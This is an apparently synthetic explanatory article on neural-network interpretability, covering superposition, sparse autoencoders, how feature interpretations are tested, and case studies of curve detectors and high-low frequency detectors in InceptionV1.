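# Case studies of individual features in vision and language networks, and how their interpretations are verified

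## What an interpretation of a feature claims, and how it can be wrong

In research on artificial neural networks, a feature is a neuron, or a direction in a network's activations, that seems to stand for something a person can name, such as a curve, Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. An interpretation is a claim about what makes the feature active and how it affects the network's output. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks, collect such claims partly to explain how a network arrives at its answers, and partly because a correct interpretation could let engineers monitor a network for a particular kind of content or change its behaviour by changing one number. If the interpretation is wrong, the engineers are monitoring something other than what they think.

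### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, which training has set, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to get its activation. A common function is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a neuron with inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has an activation of 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is about −3.02 and its activation is zero. In convolutional networks, the usual type for images, a neuron applies the same weights at every position and produces a map of activations. In a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one),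 a neuron has one activation per token.

The activations of a layer with 500 neurons are a point in a 500-dimensional space, called the activation space, where each neuron is one axis. A direction in this space is any weighted combination of neurons, and its activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations.

Researchers have not agreed on which directions count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Restricting the word to properties that people understand would exclude regularities that a network has learned but nobody has yet recognised. They settle loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this definition is slightly circular. The idea that features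 are directions is also a hypothesis, which *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) treats as at best a useful approximation.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, a Google image classifier. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, includes images optimised to activate this neuron, and they show cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They considered whether some subtle property unites these inputs, but rejected the idea because whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts appear as separate things in the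 optimised images.

Polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings.

The most widely accepted explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, those with overlapping directions appear slightly active too. Sparsity limits the interference, because features that are each active on few inputs are rarely active together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features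 are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less overlap.

Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature with activation 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. InceptionV1 seems to do something similar. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in layer mixed4c that responds only to cars, and in the next layer the network spreads that car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs.

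Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single on/off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron is active on A alone, the model predicts the next token perfectly on A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss (prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is active on either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron becomes polysemantic.

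If meaningful directions do overlap, researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites each list of activations **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁(**x**)**d**₁ + f₂(**x**)**d**₂ + …

Here **b** is a constant, each **d** is a direction, and each f is the activation of the feature with that direction, which the SAE computes from **x** with one layer of weights and a ReLU. Training penalises the difference between **x** and the sum, and also the total size of the feature activations. The second penalty pushes most activations to zero. For a language model with 512 neurons in the layer under study, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. Training uses neither human concepts nor the model's output. The SAE therefore produces directions without labels, and each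 label we add is a hypothesis that needs the same tests as a label on a neuron.

### Five claims in one sentence

The statement "This feature detects X" usually contains five claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another. Researchers test these claims in several ways. Dataset examples are real inputs shown with the feature's activation on them. Feature visualisation starts from noise and alters an image step by step to raise the activation as far as possible. Researchers also build synthetic inputs, which let them control what varies. Ablation removes the feature's contribution by setting it to zero or to a typical value. Steering fixes the feature at a chosen value while the network runs. Researchers can also read the weights into and out of a feature. In a language model, these include the logit weights, which give how much the feature directly raises or lowers the score of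 each possible next token.

| Claim | Tests that bear on it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is active when X is present | Dataset examples with the strongest activations | The strongest examples lack X |
| X itself causes the activation | Feature visualisation; synthetic inputs that vary X alone; weights from earlier layers | The activation stays the same when X goes and its usual surroundings remain |
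| The feature responds to little else | Dataset examples from the whole range of activations; varied optimised images | Unrelated content accounts for a large share of the activations |
| The feature responds to most instances of X | Instances of X gathered without regard to the feature; synthetic inputs that cover the varieties of X | The feature is inactive on many instances of X |
| The network uses the feature | Ablation; steering; weights to later layers or to the output | Ablation and steering leave the relevant outputs unchanged, and no other unit makes up for the loss |

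Later researchers group such tests differently. Those studying curve detectors use the categories of causality, generality and purity, while Bricken and colleagues test five claims about SAE features.

Neuron 143 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1 shows how what a neuron detects can be confused with something that usually appears alongside it. Its optimised image in *Feature Visualization* has eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. *Feature Visualization* also generated several optimised images that had to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves. This suggested that the neuron detects fur texture, and the dataset examples support that reading, since they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. Dog heads in photographs nearly always have fur, so a quick look at the strongest examples would not have shown that the label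 "dog head" was wrong.

Optimised images help here because everything in them is there to raise the activation. But a single image may show only one of the things a feature responds to, and optimisation without constraints tends to produce patterns that don't occur in real photographs. Dataset examples show more variety if they are drawn from the whole range of activations. If a neuron responded strongly to cats and moderately to cars, its top twenty images would contain only cats. Olah and colleagues concede that even their full set of tests does not rule out the possibility that a feature also responds to a rare second stimulus.

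Finding missed instances, where X is present but the feature is inactive, requires a different way of sampling. A researcher who collects only inputs that activate the feature will never find these cases, however many inputs they collect.

A feature can track a property faithfully without affecting the network's output, so showing that the network uses the feature requires separate evidence. Ablation tests this on ordinary inputs, but if the output doesn't change, the result is ambiguous when other units carry the same information. Steering sets the feature to a chosen value and can show that the feature influences the output at that value. If the value is far above any that real inputs produce, the experiment reveals little about what the feature ordinarily does.

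### Specificity and sensitivity: an invented example

Two of the claims can be tested by counting. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000,000 tokens, 2,000 contain X. The feature is active on 1,500 tokens, and 1,200 of these contain X.

| | X present | X absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Feature inactive | 800 | 997,700 | 998,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

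In this literature, specificity means the share of the feature's activations on which X is present, here 1,200 out of 1,500, or 80%. Other fields call this precision. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of instances of X on which the feature is active, here 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%. A feature active on 1,500 random tokens would coincide with X about three times, so 80% is strong evidence of a connection. But 300 activations remain unexplained, and the feature misses 800 instances of X.

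Statisticians use "specificity" for something else, the true-negative rate, which is the share of tokens without X on which the feature is inactive. Here it is 997,700 out of 998,000, or about 99.97%. This rate is almost uninformative, because when X is rare, any feature that is seldom active scores close to 100%. Even if all 1,500 activations fell on tokens without X, the rate would still be 99.85%.

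Specificity in the sense of precision depends on how common X is in the sample. If X were ten times rarer and the feature responded to each kind of token as before, it would be active on 120 tokens with X and about 300 without, and its specificity would fall from 80% to about 29%. A specificity percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows the composition of the data. Specificity also depends on the activation threshold. Counting only strong activations often raises specificity and can never raise sensitivity.

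### From receptive fields to *Zoom In*

Many of these tests come from neuroscience. Physiologists describe a visual neuron by its receptive field, the region of the visual field where a stimulus changes its response, and by tuning curves, which plot the response against a property such as the angle of a line. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1962 study of the cat's visual cortex is the classic reference. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported human neurons that each seemed to respond to one person, including a "Halle Berry" neuron that responded to photographs and drawings of her and to her written name. Feucht and Bau note that one of the paper's authors has since come to doubt this line of work.

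Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, brought the optimised stimulus to artificial networks. They were dissatisfied with looking at the strongest dataset examples, because it is unclear how many to keep, what they have in common and which part of each one matters. They searched instead for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the neuron's activation on input x and ρ fixes the overall size of the input, so that the search cannot succeed by making every pixel more extreme. Starting from random pixels, the method repeatedly moves x in the direction that raises h fastest. Nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern. The researchers also fed each neuron's optimised pattern to the other neurons, an early check on specificity, and found that the patterns were mostly specific to their own neuron. The networks were small,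 however, and their training data consisted of handwritten digits and tiny patches of natural images.

Four years later, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues questioned whether single neurons were special. They collected the images with the highest activations along each of several random directions in activation space, and found that these sets looked as coherent as those for single neurons. They judged coherence by looking at the top images, which tests only the weakest of the five claims.

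*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured how well neurons match human concepts, instead of relying on inspection. For each neuron, it marked the image regions where the neuron's activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with human outlines of some 1,200 concepts. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area. Applying a random rotation to a layer of 256 neurons, which preserves all the layer's information but replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons, reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. This means single neurons are more interpretable than random directions, at least for the labelled concepts. But 4% is a low threshold, and a neuron that passes it may also respond to many other things. *Feature Visualization* reached a compatible conclusion by visual inspection, finding that random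 directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons.

Researchers then disputed whether interpretable neurons matter. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) scored each neuron for class selectivity, which runs from 0 (the same average activation for every class of image) to 1 (active for one class only). They then ablated neurons one at a time to test whether losing the more selective ones did more harm. The correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in one for small colour photographs, where losing a more selective neuron tended to do less harm.

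*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) confirmed the weak link with overall accuracy and then looked at individual classes. Ablating one neuron that responds to beds, in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Both are places with beds, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, although the largest of 365 differences will always look somewhat impressive.

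Both results are harder to interpret because, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out, ablating one neuron can mislead when others duplicate it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that the same line of work penalised class selectivity during training and found that networks do not need it. This finding is a serious objection to the idea that networks depend on selective neurons, but a weaker one to an interpretation of a particular neuron, which concerns what that neuron does in the network as trained. Class selectivity is also a poor measure of meaning, because a neuron that responded only to curves would score low, since curves occur in images of every class. Morcos and colleagues state that they did not examine selectivity for features.

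*Zoom In* proposes treating each interpretation of a neuron as an empirical claim that further experiments could refute. Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying neurons in InceptionV1 and thought most of them were understandable. They attributed part of the disagreement over such interpretations to a lack of clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that correlates with the object. With sceptics in mind, they chose curve detectors as their first detailed case, because these fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts that networks contain, and ear or face detectors, which many doubt.

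## Curve detectors in an image classifier

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI described the neurons' behaviour in 2020, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) examined how earlier layers produce it. InceptionV1 was trained to sort ImageNet photographs into categories such as dog breeds, and the curve detectors formed during this training even though nothing in it directly rewarded curve detection.

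Researchers chose to study curves partly for practical reasons. A computer can draw curves easily, and only a few layers separate curve detectors from the pixels, so a patient researcher can trace every connection back to the input. Detecting curves is also difficult, since classical computer vision arguably still lacks a reliable method for finding them in varied photographs.

The team divided the statement that these neurons detect curves into four claims. Causality is the claim that curves themselves activate the neurons, rather than something that tends to appear with them. Generality means that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours, brightnesses and textures. Purity means that they have no meaningful second function. The family claim is that the ten neurons together cover every orientation. Generality is weaker than high sensitivity, because a neuron could respond to every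 variety of curve in a clean drawing and still be inactive on most curves in photographs. The work on photographs needed a lot of manual labour, so most of it concerned one neuron, number 379 in the layer (3b:379).

### Optimised images and photographs

Feature visualisation produced only curves, even when the team added a diversity term, which rewards images for differing from one another. This supports the claim that curves cause the neurons to fire, and it makes a mixture like the cat-and-car neuron unlikely. But an optimised image shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, so it would not reveal a weaker response to something unrelated. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023), Chris Olah compared such images to variable names in a computer program, because they give some evidence of what a neuron does but do not settle it. Later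 studies have raised broader doubts about feature visualisation.

The team used ImageNet to study the rest of the activation range. Neuron 3b:379 is active in about 11% of cases. The input to its ReLU averages about −200, so the neuron is far from active on a typical image patch. Among positive activations, frequency falls exponentially as the activation rises.

The team sampled patches at random from the whole range, including negative sums. The patches with the strongest activations contained curves like the one in the optimised image. Those with weak activations contained imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly off in orientation. Sums near zero came mostly from straight lines and patches without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. The most negative sums came from curves rotated further than that. We would expect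 this gradual decline from a curve detector, although a random sample can easily miss a rare second stimulus.

Many of the patches with the strongest activations show clocks. A clock has a round rim, but it also has hands and numerals, and the photographs alone don't reveal which of these matters. The team settled this with attribution, which divides a neuron's response among the neurons of the previous layer. Before the ReLU, the value of 3b:379 is

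z = b + Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation of an earlier neuron at one position in the window, wᵢ is the weight that connects it to 3b:379, and b is a constant. Each product wᵢaᵢ is the amount that one earlier neuron adds to the total or takes away. An earlier neuron with an activation of 50 and a weight of 2 contributes 100. One with an activation of 300 and a weight of zero contributes nothing, however conspicuous the thing it responds to.

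To make the products readable, the team optimised images to activate the earlier neurons in proportion to the absolute size of their products, so that inhibitory influences would also show. The resulting images contained curves. This counts against reading 3b:379 as a clock detector, because its input comes from neurons that respond to the curved parts of the patch.

Attribution is also limited because it goes back only one layer. It turns the products into a picture by optimising for the earlier neurons, so any misunderstanding of those neurons would carry over into the picture. The sum is also slightly simplified. A narrow intermediate step with its own ReLU sits between mixed3a and the curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they show for these neurons omit that ReLU.

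The team then drew a fixed number of patches at random from each band of 100 units of activation, so that strong responses would be well represented. Cammarata labelled the patches, more than 800 in all, by hand without seeing the activations. He called a patch a "curve" if it had a curve close to the preferred orientation across most of its width, and an "imperfect curve" if that curve had at least one significant defect. An "opposing curve" was more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation, and an "unrelated" patch had no curve. When the team compared these labels with the activations, the groups separated cleanly.

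Even so, many patches that activated the neuron had neither of the two favourable labels. Attribution revealed faint curves in many of them, and the team suggested that the neuron detected curves better than the labeller did. After labelling hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the test. He labelled the patches without seeing the activations so that the check would be independent of the network, and attribution relies on the network. A second labeller with no stake in the interpretation would have been a better check.

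### Counting activations and weighing them

Sampling equal numbers of patches from every activation band overstates how often strong activations occur. Across ImageNet, nearly all the activations of 3b:379 are weak, and strong ones are too rare to see on a plot of frequencies. Only a small fraction of the patches with weak or zero activation are curves, but there are so many of these patches that they include most of those labelled as curves.

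Taken at face value, this means that the neuron misses most curves, but the team attributed the result at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. In a million patches, the neuron is inactive on about 890,000. If the labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1% of those, 8,900 patches would be wrongly counted as misses, which could easily outnumber the genuine curves with strong activations. The team therefore published no precision-recall curve, and the neuron's sensitivity on photographs remains unknown.

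They proposed weighting each activation by its size instead. If p(a) is the frequency of activation a, the neuron's average activation is Σ a·p(a), and each term in this sum is the contribution that activations of one size make to the average. The share that belongs to a class of patches c, such as curves, is

share(c) = Σ a · p(a) · p(c | a) ⁄ Σ a · p(a)

where p(c | a) is the fraction of patches with activation a that have the label c. The rationale is that later neurons multiply the activation by a weight, so an activation of 600 passes on twelve times as much as an activation of 50. An invented example with 1,000 active patches shows the difference.

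| Activation | Patches | Of these, curves | Total activation | Of this, from curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 800 | 80 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| 200 | 150 | 90 | 30,000 | 18,000 |
| 600 | 50 | 50 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 220 | 100,000 | 52,000 |

Curves make up 22% of the active patches but account for 52% of the activation. The strongest group makes up 5% of the patches and 30% of the activation. Similarly, in an exact exponential distribution, activations above three times the mean make up about 5% of the cases and 20% of the total.

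For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total. The team considers this measure conservative because some later operations favour strong activations even more. Max pooling, for example, passes on only the highest value in a neighbourhood. The team attributes the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. That may be true of most of it, but 45% is a large share to explain without a second round of labelling. The 55% figure alone would be weak evidence of purity. It is more convincing alongside the attribution images and the experiments in which the researchers knew exactly what each input contained.

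### Drawn curves, angles and rotated photographs

Photographs aren't labelled with the radius and orientation of curves, and automatic comparison with labelled concepts works badly for curve detectors. The *Network Dissection* results for mixed3b list many likely curve detectors as weak matches for something else, often an object that such an early layer could hardly detect. The team therefore drew its own stimuli, as physiologists do when they study the visual cortex, and varied one property at a time.

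The researchers first drew curves over a range of orientations and curvatures and recorded the activation for each combination. The curves that activated a neuron most strongly matched the orientation and curvature of its optimised image, and raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on ImageNet. Activations have a much longer tail than a normal distribution, in which such a value would be practically impossible. The figure therefore mostly shows that a clean drawing activates these neurons more strongly than almost anything in a photograph.

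The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii. They responded to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tight, because a tight arc is more likely to include a stretch at the preferred orientation. A full circle contains a curve at every orientation, and a straight line contains none. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference. These results are the main evidence that the detectors generalize.

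The neurons also respond partly to straight edges at the right orientation, so the researchers tested whether roundness matters or whether any shape at that orientation would do. They could not test every shape, so they chose angles, two straight lines that meet at a corner, as the most informative alternative. An angle produced some activation when either line ran along the tangent of the preferred curve, and the most when the two lines together came closest to the curve's shape. When the researchers rounded off the corner in stages, the strongest activation rose at each stage, which shows that roundness adds to the part of the response that orientation accounts for.

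The drawings also showed that changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice easily could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The team found the same fragility in other neuron families, as early as the network's second layer, and noted that an adversary who could alter every pixel could probably cause much larger shifts. An interpretation can therefore be right about ordinary images and still fail to predict the activation on an adversarial image.

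To test the family claim, the researchers took photographs that activated one curve detector, rotated them, and recorded the activations of the whole family. Each neuron's tuning curve had a single peak around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) writes this pattern as f(g·x) = g·f(x), where x is an image patch, f lists the activations of the ten neurons, and g is a rotation. If the ten neurons' preferred orientations were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and rotating the patch by 36 degrees would move each activation in the list to the neighbouring neuron. The real family satisfies the equation only approximately.

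A tuning curve can mislead unless researchers also look at photographs. Judging by drawn stimuli, neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, seems to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles, which would normally suggest a polysemantic neuron. Its dataset examples show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team thinks it detects tilted circles in three dimensions, which would explain why it responds to several parts of the rim. They acknowledge that choosing between "curve" and "cup rim" is partly a judgement call in this layer, where features shift from abstract shapes to objects.

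Curve detectors also appear in other networks, which bears on universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks develop similar features. Olah and colleagues show curve detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but call the evidence anecdotal because they had not yet compared networks thoroughly. Earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah and colleagues note that a sceptic could argue that such neurons may still detect different things. A more deliberate test used a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which the researchers forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. The network classified images poorly because nobody had tuned it, but it developed curve detectors in the corresponding layer. This result is informative because the design guaranteed rotated copies of whatever features the network learned, without specifying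 that any of them would detect curves.

### Combing

In the optimised images, small lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, which the label "curve detector" doesn't cover. The team calls this combing. It occurs in curve detectors from many networks, including ones trained on pictures of places instead of objects, and in line detectors. There is weak evidence for it in animals too. When another team searched for the best stimulus for a neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex, one of the strongest was a circle with lines protruding from it.

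Nobody has established the cause of combing. The perpendicular lines may help to recognise common round objects, such as wheels with spokes and clock faces with marks around the rim. The neurons may also have a secondary role in detecting fur. Perpendicular lines may also provide contrast with the curve itself, as a change of colour across the curve does. Alternatively, combing may be a by-product of how the neurons are constructed. Edge detectors in an early layer receive negative weights from neurons that respond to perpendicular lines, and later neurons might use this arrangement to limit how strongly other signals can inhibit them.

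These explanations have different implications for purity. If combing is a by-product, the existing label needs only a minor qualification, but if it helps detect fur, the detectors have a second, closely related function. The effect is large enough to matter in at least one practical application. When the team used attribution from the curve detectors to trace curves in photographs, unwanted perpendicular lines appeared in the tracings.

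### Rebuilding the detector by hand

The weights show how the network computes the curve detectors' responses. Some neurons in InceptionV1's first layers respond to simple edges at particular angles. Later layers combine the outputs of these neurons to detect short line segments, then longer lines and rough curves, and finally the curves that the mixed3b detectors respond to.

The last step is the easiest to interpret. Each early curve detector in mixed3a connects to a curve detector in mixed3b through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for a small piece of curve at each point along a larger one. When they have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. When their orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are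 often stronger at the end where the two are better aligned. The whole pattern rotates from one curve detector to the next, so a reader who understands one largely understands the other nine.

If this account of the algorithm is right, someone who knows it should be able to write working weights without copying them. *Curve Circuits* tests this with an "artificial artificial neural network", which Olah first built and Cammarata extended. According to Olah's (2020) slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, leading up to the curve detectors. The result has around 50,000 parameters, none of which came from the trained network.

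The researchers then presented the same drawn curves to both sets of neurons. Over a range of radii and orientations, the activations of the hand-made curve detectors approximated those of the trained ones. This is stronger evidence for the theory than a coherent explanation alone, because a badly mistaken theory would probably not have produced weights that work. An error in any of the five layers would tend to disrupt the layers above it.

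The hand-made network reproduced the geometry of curve detection but not the original's robustness to changes in colour and texture, which makes curve detection useful on photographs. In the trained network, Cammarata traced how neurons for shapes take in signals from neurons for texture, colour and other surface properties, layer by layer. The hand-made network's success therefore supports the account of how curves activate the neurons much more than an account of their generality.

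The match is also limited evidence for purity. Two different algorithms can give similar responses to drawn curves, and only the trained network's weights show which one it uses. Those weights include many small connections whose role Olah and colleagues say they don't understand. If some of these made the neuron respond to a rare second stimulus, the hand-made version would lack that response, and a comparison on curves alone would not reveal the difference.

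The curve detectors' outgoing weights provide evidence that the network uses them. In the next layer, the detectors feed neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and the connections are arranged as one would expect. The wiring for circles repeats at different scales, with small curve detectors combining into small circle detectors in the early layers and large ones into large circle detectors in later layers. Olah's slides report that when researchers removed a different neuron, a detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. Removing a neuron tests its effect on the final output, whereas its connections to the next layer are only indirect evidence of that effect.

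### Curve features missing from the neurons

The neurons in the curve detector family do not quite cover every orientation on their own. The team plotted their responses as a radial tuning curve, a circular plot in which the distance from the centre at each angle shows the response to a curve of that orientation. The plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Some "double curve" neurons, which the team left out of the family, help to fill these gaps. Each responds to curves at two very different orientations.

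A polysemantic neuron next to a gap in an otherwise regular family suggests superposition, so the network might represent the missing orientations along directions that no single neuron matches. To test this, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five early layers, including mixed3b. The mixed3b SAE had eight times as many features as input neurons and covered only the branch where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors. Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often because most positions in a photograph produce small ones.

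The comparison also required an exact copy of the original network. A widely used version of InceptionV1 for another programming framework handled one normalisation step slightly differently, and Gorton found that this significantly changed the network's behaviour. If the error had gone unnoticed, it might have been the cause of any difference between the new features and the old neurons.

Gorton tested the SAE features on drawn curves, as the OpenAI team had done with the neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to orientations that no neuron covered, filling several of the gaps. The gaps were therefore at least partly a result of examining neurons one at a time, and the network represents more orientations than the original study found.

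The SAE also split neurons that respond to more than one thing. One neuron in mixed3b, which responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. Double curve neuron 359 split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and another double curve detector. The last of these is odd if SAEs are meant to separate such mixtures. Gorton suspected that the SAE had failed and trained two more with a heavier penalty on feature activations. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the two single curve features rose.

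This trend fits the suspicion, but it also shows that which features are found depends on a setting the researcher chooses. The double curve detector looks like a real unit of the network under a light penalty and like an artefact under a heavy one. Gorton describes the paper as a very early report that gives examples rather than a systematic defence of the general pattern. The tests mainly used dataset examples, optimised images and drawn curves, which provide evidence about what activates the new features but not about whether later layers use them.

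More recently, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argued that the orientation of a curve is one continuous quantity, which both the neurons and the SAE features split into separate pieces. Its method resembles an SAE, but each feature can occupy a space of several dimensions, called a block, instead of a single direction. One block stayed active for curves at every orientation and reconstructed the full range as a continuous set. On this account, 3b:379 still responds to curves near a particular orientation, but it captures only part of a larger feature. The method has an advantage over an SAE here because a circle of orientations fits in a block but not in a single direction. The result shows that one block is enough to represent orientation, but not that the network treats orientation as one quantity.

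The block also offered an explanation for why some curve-detecting families repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360. The researchers found a component in the block that varies with twice the angle, as cos 2θ does, and so returns to the same value after half a turn. According to *Structuring Sparsity*, those families read from this component.

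## High-low frequency detectors and their counterpart in mouse visual cortex

Researchers had reason to expect curve detectors, since physiologists had already found them in animals and it is easy to guess why a vision system would need them. If researchers can only make sense of features they expect, they will miss much of what a network has learned. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) examines an unexpected family of neurons, which the researchers found while cataloguing the early layers of InceptionV1. These fifteen neurons are in mixed3a, one layer before the curve detectors, and seem to respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other.

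The name refers to spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern repeats over a given distance. Mesh, feathers and small print have a high spatial frequency, while an out-of-focus background has a low one.

### Optimised, photographed and drawn images

The optimised images for these neurons all combine a high-frequency half with a low-frequency half. When the team added a diversity term for neuron 3a:136, the contrast remained in every image. The photographs that activated this neuron most strongly often show a sharp, textured object, such as a microphone's latticework or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, against a blurred background. Others show the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark.

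Schubert and colleagues distinguish these neurons from boundary detectors because of examples like the watermark. Texture usually changes at the edge of an object, so both kinds of neuron would be active on many of the same photographs. But high-low frequency detectors can also be active where the frequency changes and no object ends. An object boundary with the same texture on both sides would be just as useful a test.

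To control the frequency contrast directly, the researchers drew images in which a fine pattern met a coarse one. They rotated the arrangement and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, recording each neuron's activation for every combination. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and the family's tuning curves together covered all 360 degrees. Covering the full circle matters because a half turn swaps the fine and coarse sides, and a neuron that responds to one arrangement does not respond to its reverse.

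Every drawn image contained a change of frequency, so this experiment could not reveal a response to something unrelated. The photographs were those with the strongest activations, so weaker activations were not examined. There is less evidence of specificity here than for the curve detectors, which were checked against 800 hand-labelled patches, and the case for the interpretation depends more on the weights.

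### Factorising the weights

A high-low frequency detector could get its orientation in two ways. The previous layer, conv2d2, might contain neurons that respond to oriented changes in frequency, and mixed3a would then refine them, much as later curve detectors refine earlier ones. Alternatively, conv2d2 might only contain neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture in general, and the orientation would come from where in its window the detector responds to each.

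The weights support the explanation based on arrangement. Most of the earlier neurons with strong connections to 3a:110 either excite it on the left of its window and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The same two groups of neurons connect to the other detectors in the same pattern, rotated to different angles.

To check that these groups were real, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple patterns. If W(p, c) is the weight from earlier neuron c at position p to a given detector, the approximation is

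W(p, c) ≈ s₁(p)h₁(c) + s₂(p)h₂(c)

Each h is a list with one number for every earlier neuron, and all the detectors share the same two lists. Each s is a map with one number for every position in the window, and every detector has its own pair of maps. For example, with nine positions and 200 earlier neurons, a detector would have 1,800 weights, which the factorisation would reduce to 18 map values and the two shared lists.

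The numbers in the lists cannot be negative, unlike those in the maps. Without this restriction, a single list with positive numbers for one group and negative numbers for the other might fit almost as well, because the groups have opposite effects at each position.

NMF returns as many factors as the researcher requests, so obtaining two does not prove that the network uses two. The team therefore tested what each factor responds to. An image optimised for one factor showed generic fine texture, and an image for the other showed generic coarse texture. To rule out a preference for one particular pattern, the team also drew single-frequency stimuli at various frequencies and rotations. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, as the interpretation predicted, and rotation had little effect on either.

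The maps for the two factors are almost exact opposites, so where the high-frequency factor excites a detector, the low-frequency factor inhibits it. In a simplified detector with one position on each side, fine texture might have a weight of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and coarse texture the reverse. Fine texture on the left and coarse on the right would give a sum of 2. The opposite arrangement would give −2, which the ReLU turns into zero, and a uniform texture would give zero because its two sides cancel.

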